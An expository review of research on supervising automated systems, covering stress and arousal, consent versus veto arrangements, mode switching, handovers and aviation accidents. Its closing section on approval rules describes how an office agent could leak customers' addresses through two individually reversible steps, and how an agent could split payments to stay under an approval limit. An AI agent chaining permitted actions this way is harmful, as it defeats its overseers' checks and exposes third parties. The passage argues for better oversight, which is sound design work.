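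In the Yerkes-Dodson experiments behind the inverted-U account, mice had to choose the lighter of two passages and received a shock if they chose wrongly. They learned fastest with moderate shocks when the difference in brightness was hard to see, but when it was easy to see, they learned faster the stronger the shocks were. So even the original data show an inverted U only for the harder tasks.

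The curve applies to supervisors only if every stressor moves people along a single scale. That is doubtful if Warm is right about vigilance, because a person can be both sleepy and stressed at the end of a long watch. Noise and sleep loss might still act on the same scale, but a designer would need a way to measure where an operator is on it.

We also have to assume that performance has a single peak whose position depends on task difficulty. Clare's results fit this only in part. People destroyed more hostile targets in sessions that began with the middle interval than in other sessions, but they found and tracked targets about equally well with the middle and long intervals. Piechowski's results fit worse. Sleep loss should lower arousal, and on this account lower arousal should harm performance less on difficult tasks than on easy ones. Yet docking got worse only at the difficult levels.

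Finally, people can compensate for a stressor, which the account does not allow for. The Berlin students made more effort when they were sleepy, and they caught an error that alert students missed.

The curve can fit any result. A defender could say here that the effort raised people's arousal again and moved them back towards the peak. If a stressor improves performance, the explanation is that people were to the left of the peak. If it worsens performance, they were to the right, and if nothing changes, they crossed from one side to the other. Most of these experiments compare only two levels of a stressor, so they can't rule out any of these explanations.

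In 1989, Hancock and Warm proposed a better version, which replaces the peak with a broad plateau and a steep drop at each end. On the plateau, people keep their performance steady by adapting, and past either end they no longer can. This fits the Berlin results, including the extra effort and the slower second task. It also means that steady performance is poor evidence that an operator is coping. An employer would learn more by watching the tasks the operator considers less important, because they suffer first. However, the employer cannot use the model to work out where the plateau ends for a particular person on a particular night.

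### What the experiments have not combined

Nearly all of these experiments varied one stressor while everyone worked under the same arrangement. The Berlin group compared two aids, but neither acted without the student's approval. So we know something about how sleep loss affects approvers and how boredom affects people who watch drones, but very little about whether either stressor does more harm under one arrangement than the other. Real shifts also combine stressors. A night operator may be bored for five hours and then have 20 seconds to deal with an emergency.

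Another limitation is that many participants were students or other young volunteers, who may lack the routines that experienced operators rely on under pressure. The participants were also in no danger. In the Duke experiment, a person who crashed the drone stood to lose a chance at a $100 gift card. No laboratory can ethically reproduce the situation of the USS Vincennes crew, who believed that a fighter was attacking their ship.

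Making the missing comparison would also take many participants, because each person can experience an unexpected first failure only once. Suppose researchers tested rested and sleepless people under both consent and exception, with 16 people in each of the four groups, and about half caught the failure. Sleep loss would have to cut the catch rate by about 50 percentage points more under one arrangement than under the other for the difference to be statistically significant. To detect a difference of 20 points, the researchers would need about 100 people per group. Airlines and power companies already test their crews in simulators, and they could collect that many cases over several years by adding an unannounced failure to some late-night sessions.

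## Switching between the two arrangements during operation

A supervisor may be alert at ten in the morning and drowsy at four, or have nothing to do in open water and too much to do near a port. Designers could therefore have the system wait for approval at some times and act unless stopped at others, rather than use one arrangement for the whole shift. This switching is called adaptive if the system decides when to change over and adaptable if the person decides.

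Suppose a ship's software normally requests the officer's approval for each turn. With adaptable switching, she can press a button when the radio gets busy, and from then on the ship turns unless she objects. With adaptive switching, the software might make the same change itself after she leaves three requests unanswered.

Porat and colleagues describe an adaptable design by Calhoun and colleagues, in which drone operators moved between four modes during a mission, from manual control to ready-made manoeuvres. The operators wanted the further flexibility to use several modes within one task. But an overloaded operator may be too busy to notice the need to switch. An adaptive system avoids this problem by switching modes itself, but has to estimate the operator's state. According to *Adaptive automation*, a study of distracted driving, such a system could take over work when it detects a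 high workload, or hand control back to re-engage a person who seems inattentive.

It isn't clear that changing the level of automation according to performance is better than changing it as time passes. *Adaptive Automation for Multiple Aerial Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues, 2013) tested each method on a separate group, and the groups performed about equally well. However, the group with performance-based changes had more of them, which confounds the comparison. The researchers recommended a follow-up that would match the changes between participants.

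### When pilots would give up approval

Olson and Sarter, who tested how well pilots detect conflicts under consent, also surveyed 206 airline pilots about consent, exception and full automation. The pilots strongly preferred consent, most often because it kept them in control. Their preference shifted towards exception when time was short, workload was high, or the task was not critical. About 78 per cent said that automation had surprised them at some point.

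Giving up approval makes sense for unimportant tasks but is riskier under time pressure, because a pilot is often busiest close to the ground, where a missed error can be fatal. In 1995, the crew of a Boeing 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted an unexpected straight-in approach and had to hurry. As Olson recounts, they entered "R" for a navigation point called Rozo, but in the flight computer this selected a radio beacon about 100 miles away in the opposite direction. The aircraft turned almost right round while descending among mountains. The crew took nearly a minute to realise this, and the aircraft hit the terrain. The accident shows how long an error can go unnoticed in a hurry, although the crew had entered the instruction themselves rather than failed to veto one from the computer.

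The table shows how switching to management by exception would affect a busy pilot. It assumes 1,000 proposals, 20 of them wrong, and a pilot who judges correctly whenever she responds in time. The response rates are invented.

| | Calm | Busy |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals she responds to in time | 95% | 60% |
| Right actions blocked under consent | 49 | 392 |
| Wrong actions allowed under exception | 1 | 8 |
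| Right actions blocked for each wrong one allowed | 49 | 49 |

Both arrangements work less well when pilots are busy, but in either column exception does less harm than approval unless a wrong action is more than 49 times as harmful as a missed right one. Slow responses alone are therefore no reason to switch. If late runway changes made 10 per cent of the machine's proposals wrong, that threshold would fall to nine, which would strengthen the case for keeping approval at a time when pilots least want it.

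The pilots do have a good reason that the table leaves out: answering requests is work. Olson notes that cockpit automation tends to reduce workload during the cruise, when workload is already low, and increase it during departure and arrival. One remedy is to request approval earlier, so that the crew reviews the descent while still cruising. Switching to exception removes the requests but leaves an overloaded pilot with a veto she may not have time to use. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) warns that people in this position will bear responsibility for actions they could not control.

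### Robots and operators who fought for control

Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, let both the operator and the software switch a search robot between manual and autonomous driving. The operator could drive the robot with a joypad, or click on a destination and let it drive itself. The experiments varied who drove the robot rather than who approved its actions, but the same question arises of who should decide when to switch.

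The switching software calculated how fast the robot would be approaching its destination if nothing unexpected were in the way, and subtracted its actual speed. It then smoothed this error so that a brief pause would not count:

*smoothed error = 0.06 × latest error + 0.94 × previous smoothed error*

If the robot stopped and the error stayed at its maximum of 0.1 metres per second, the smoothed error would pass the threshold of 0.07 after 20 readings. The first version of the software then took control from whoever had it, person or machine. It switched far too often in a trial, so the researchers replaced the fixed threshold with graded rules. They also stopped it from switching while the robot was reversing, since the driver was probably backing out of a corner.

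In the first experiment, 16 people drove a simulated robot across an arena and back. Noise disrupted its sensors in one area, and in another the operator had to compare pictures of rotated shapes. In the second, 12 people sent a real robot through a university building to find stuffed animals that stood for disaster victims. (A meerkat was alive and a teddy bear was dead.)

| | Manual only | Operator switches | Software switches | Either switches |
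|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated robot** | | | | |
| Time to finish (seconds) | – | 419 | 392 | 374 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | – | 44 | 29 | 33 |
| Switches per run | – | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |
| **Real robot** | | | | |
| Time to finish (seconds) | 366 | 328 | – | 350 |
| Workload rating (0 to 100) | 39 | 26 | – | 30 |
| Switches per run | – | 9.1 | – | 15.1 |

With the simulated robot, people seem to have done worst when only they could switch, but practice may explain their later improvement because they had completed that condition seven months before the others. When both people and the software could switch, the software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average run, and none for four of the 16 people. People finished 18 seconds sooner when both could switch than when only the software could. This comparison is fairer because they completed both conditions in the later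 experiment, in varying order.

With the real robot, operators who could switch finished 38 seconds sooner than they did under manual control. Letting the software switch too brought no further benefit and may have slowed them down, though that difference was not significant. Chiou and colleagues attribute this to operators and software competing for control. For example, when some operators drove closer to a hazard sign to read it, the software treated this as a failure to make progress and took over. The operators took control back, and the cycle repeated. Runs with more switches by the software took longer, which fits this explanation, but the software may also have stepped in more often for people who were already struggling.

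The software worked from a fixed goal, but the operator had changed the goal. Chiou and colleagues suggest software that infers the operator's intentions, or an interface that lets either the operator or the software refuse a handover.

Hardin and Goodrich (2009), in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control*, avoided much of this problem with simpler rules. One person supervised 200 simulated searchers looking for missing people. Some searchers began a detailed search when the supervisor confirmed that an object belonged to a missing person. The software therefore switched in response to her signal, and her orders took priority, so the searchers moved at once if she assigned them elsewhere. Hardin and Goodrich report that this joint control gave better overall performance than leaving the switching to the supervisor or the software alone. In the first of their two experiments, however, it made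 no significant difference to finding the missing people.

### A vehicle that requests help

A system can also act alone until it is uncertain and then wait for a person. For *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, Andersson and Othman (2026) showed 33 people videos of a simulated supply vehicle with a drone flying about ten seconds ahead of it. In one mission, the vehicle stopped at possible obstacles and asked the person either to let it continue or to take over. In the other, it made every decision and nobody could intervene. Neither mission put the person on the loop, with the vehicle acting unless they vetoed it, so the thesis cannot show whether requests work better than a veto.

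People felt more responsible for the outcome when the vehicle made requests (3.9 out of 7, compared with 2.9), but their mental workload was about the same. The workload finding is limited because each video ended as soon as the person chose to take over, so nobody had to drive. People also rated the vehicle as less reliable when it made requests, although the scenes were the same, possibly because they never saw how their own decisions turned out, whereas in the other mission they watched the vehicle continue safely.

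In some scenes, an out-of-date drone picture showed a truck or logs across the road, while the vehicle's own camera correctly showed a clear road. People took over in 32 per cent of these scenes, compared with 8 per cent when the two views agreed. Several were unsure how old the drone's picture was. Andersson and Othman recommend displaying the time difference, which would help with any request that relies on old information.

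### The steps of a handover

Suppose a ship's software can no longer predict the movements of a nearby tug, and the officer has to steer. A good handover has five steps:

1. Warning: the software sounds an alert while it can still steer safely, and displays the reason and the time left.
2. Redirected attention: the officer stops talking on the radio and looks at the chart.
3. Rebuilt awareness: she finds the tug, works out where it is going, and checks what the software is doing with the rudder.
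4. Transfer: she takes the wheel, the software releases it, and the screen confirms that she has control.
5. Stabilisation: she adjusts her steering until the ship holds the course she wants.

If the steps after the warning take 5, 40, 5 and 60 seconds, she needs 110 seconds. A warning 90 seconds before a collision would be too late, even if she could have her hands on the wheel in ten. (These times are invented, but drivers show a similar gap between touching the wheel and steering steadily.)

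A forced handover happens whether or not the person is ready. If an adaptive system hands control to a driver because she is inattentive, she isn't ready to take it. It would be safer for the system to alert her and keep driving until she responds. In Vogl and colleagues' study, Army aviators also understood the situation better when handovers were voluntary. But a voluntary handover may never happen if the person misses the warning, so the system needs a fallback. A ship can slow down and a car can pull over, but an aircraft's fallback has to keep it flying.

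A handover can fail even when the crew chooses it, if they have not rebuilt their awareness first. Olson describes a China Airlines Boeing 747 that lost an engine at an altitude too high for the other three to maintain. As the aircraft slowed, the autopilot applied more and more force to keep the wings level, but the displays did not make this obvious. The crew disconnected the autopilot without expecting to supply that force themselves, and the aircraft fell 30,000 feet before they regained control.

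In 1994, the transfer of control itself failed on an Airbus A300 landing at Nagoya, Japan. The copilot accidentally engaged a mode that makes the aircraft abandon its landing and climb. The pilots kept trying to land while the autopilot trimmed the nose upwards, and pushing against the controls did not override it. The aircraft pitched up until it was nearly vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people. The robot operators in Chiou's experiment lost only time to the same kind of struggle with the automation.

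Switching between consent and exception is also dangerous because it changes what happens when the person does nothing. An officer who is used to consent may leave a proposed turn unanswered, expecting the ship to hold its course. If the software has meanwhile switched to exception, the ship turns. Pilots have made similar mistakes with modes that change the meaning of an input. Near Strasbourg in 1992, an Airbus A320 crew meant to set a descent angle of about three degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode that treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft crashed several miles short of the runway.

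### Choosing the arrangement by consequence

A simpler approach is to fix the arrangement for each kind of action according to the consequences of a mistake. The system must get approval before any irreversible action and carries out the others unless the supervisor vetoes them. Nobody has to estimate the supervisor's state, and the default never changes while she is busy. If irreversible actions are rare, she may also read the approval requests more carefully.

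The rule has to consider the consequences of waiting as well as those of acting.

| | Waiting does little harm | Waiting may do irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The action can be undone** | Veto (moving a file to the bin) | Veto (turning away from a ferry) |
| **The action cannot be undone** | Approval (erasing the only backup) | Neither is safe (firing at an incoming missile) |

In the last case, people have to make most of the decision beforehand by limiting what the defences may fire at, where, and for how long.

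Whether an action can be undone also depends on somebody noticing in time. If the bin empties itself after 30 days, the supervisor's veto over a deletion is useful only if she checks the bin before then. Designers could require approval for emptying the bin, or keep the files for longer.

A harder case is a sequence of steps that are each harmless alone but harmful together. Suppose an office agent may share folders and move files without approval, because people can reverse both. On Monday, it gives an outside designer access to a folder of logos. On Thursday, while tidying up, it moves a spreadsheet with 4,000 customers' addresses into the same folder. The move would have been harmless if the folder had been private, but now the designer can download the addresses, and nobody can undo a download.

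The rule misses this because it classifies each step separately. A veto is unlikely to help, since the supervisor would have to remember on Thursday what the agent did on Monday. The system should instead check what each step would make possible, given everything that has already happened. It would then stop before moving the spreadsheet and tell her that someone outside the company would be able to read 4,000 customers' addresses. She would probably approve a request that said only "Move file?"

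A running total works better than a limit on single actions when harm builds up over many small actions. If an agent needs approval only for payments above £1,000, it can make 40 payments of £200 and spend £8,000 without asking anyone. If it also needs approval each time the total reaches another £1,000, the supervisor gets eight requests, which is few enough to read.

Neither check is complete. Software can look only for outcomes someone has thought to describe, and it needs a record of every agent's actions. If one agent shares the folder and another moves the spreadsheet, checking each agent separately will find nothing wrong.
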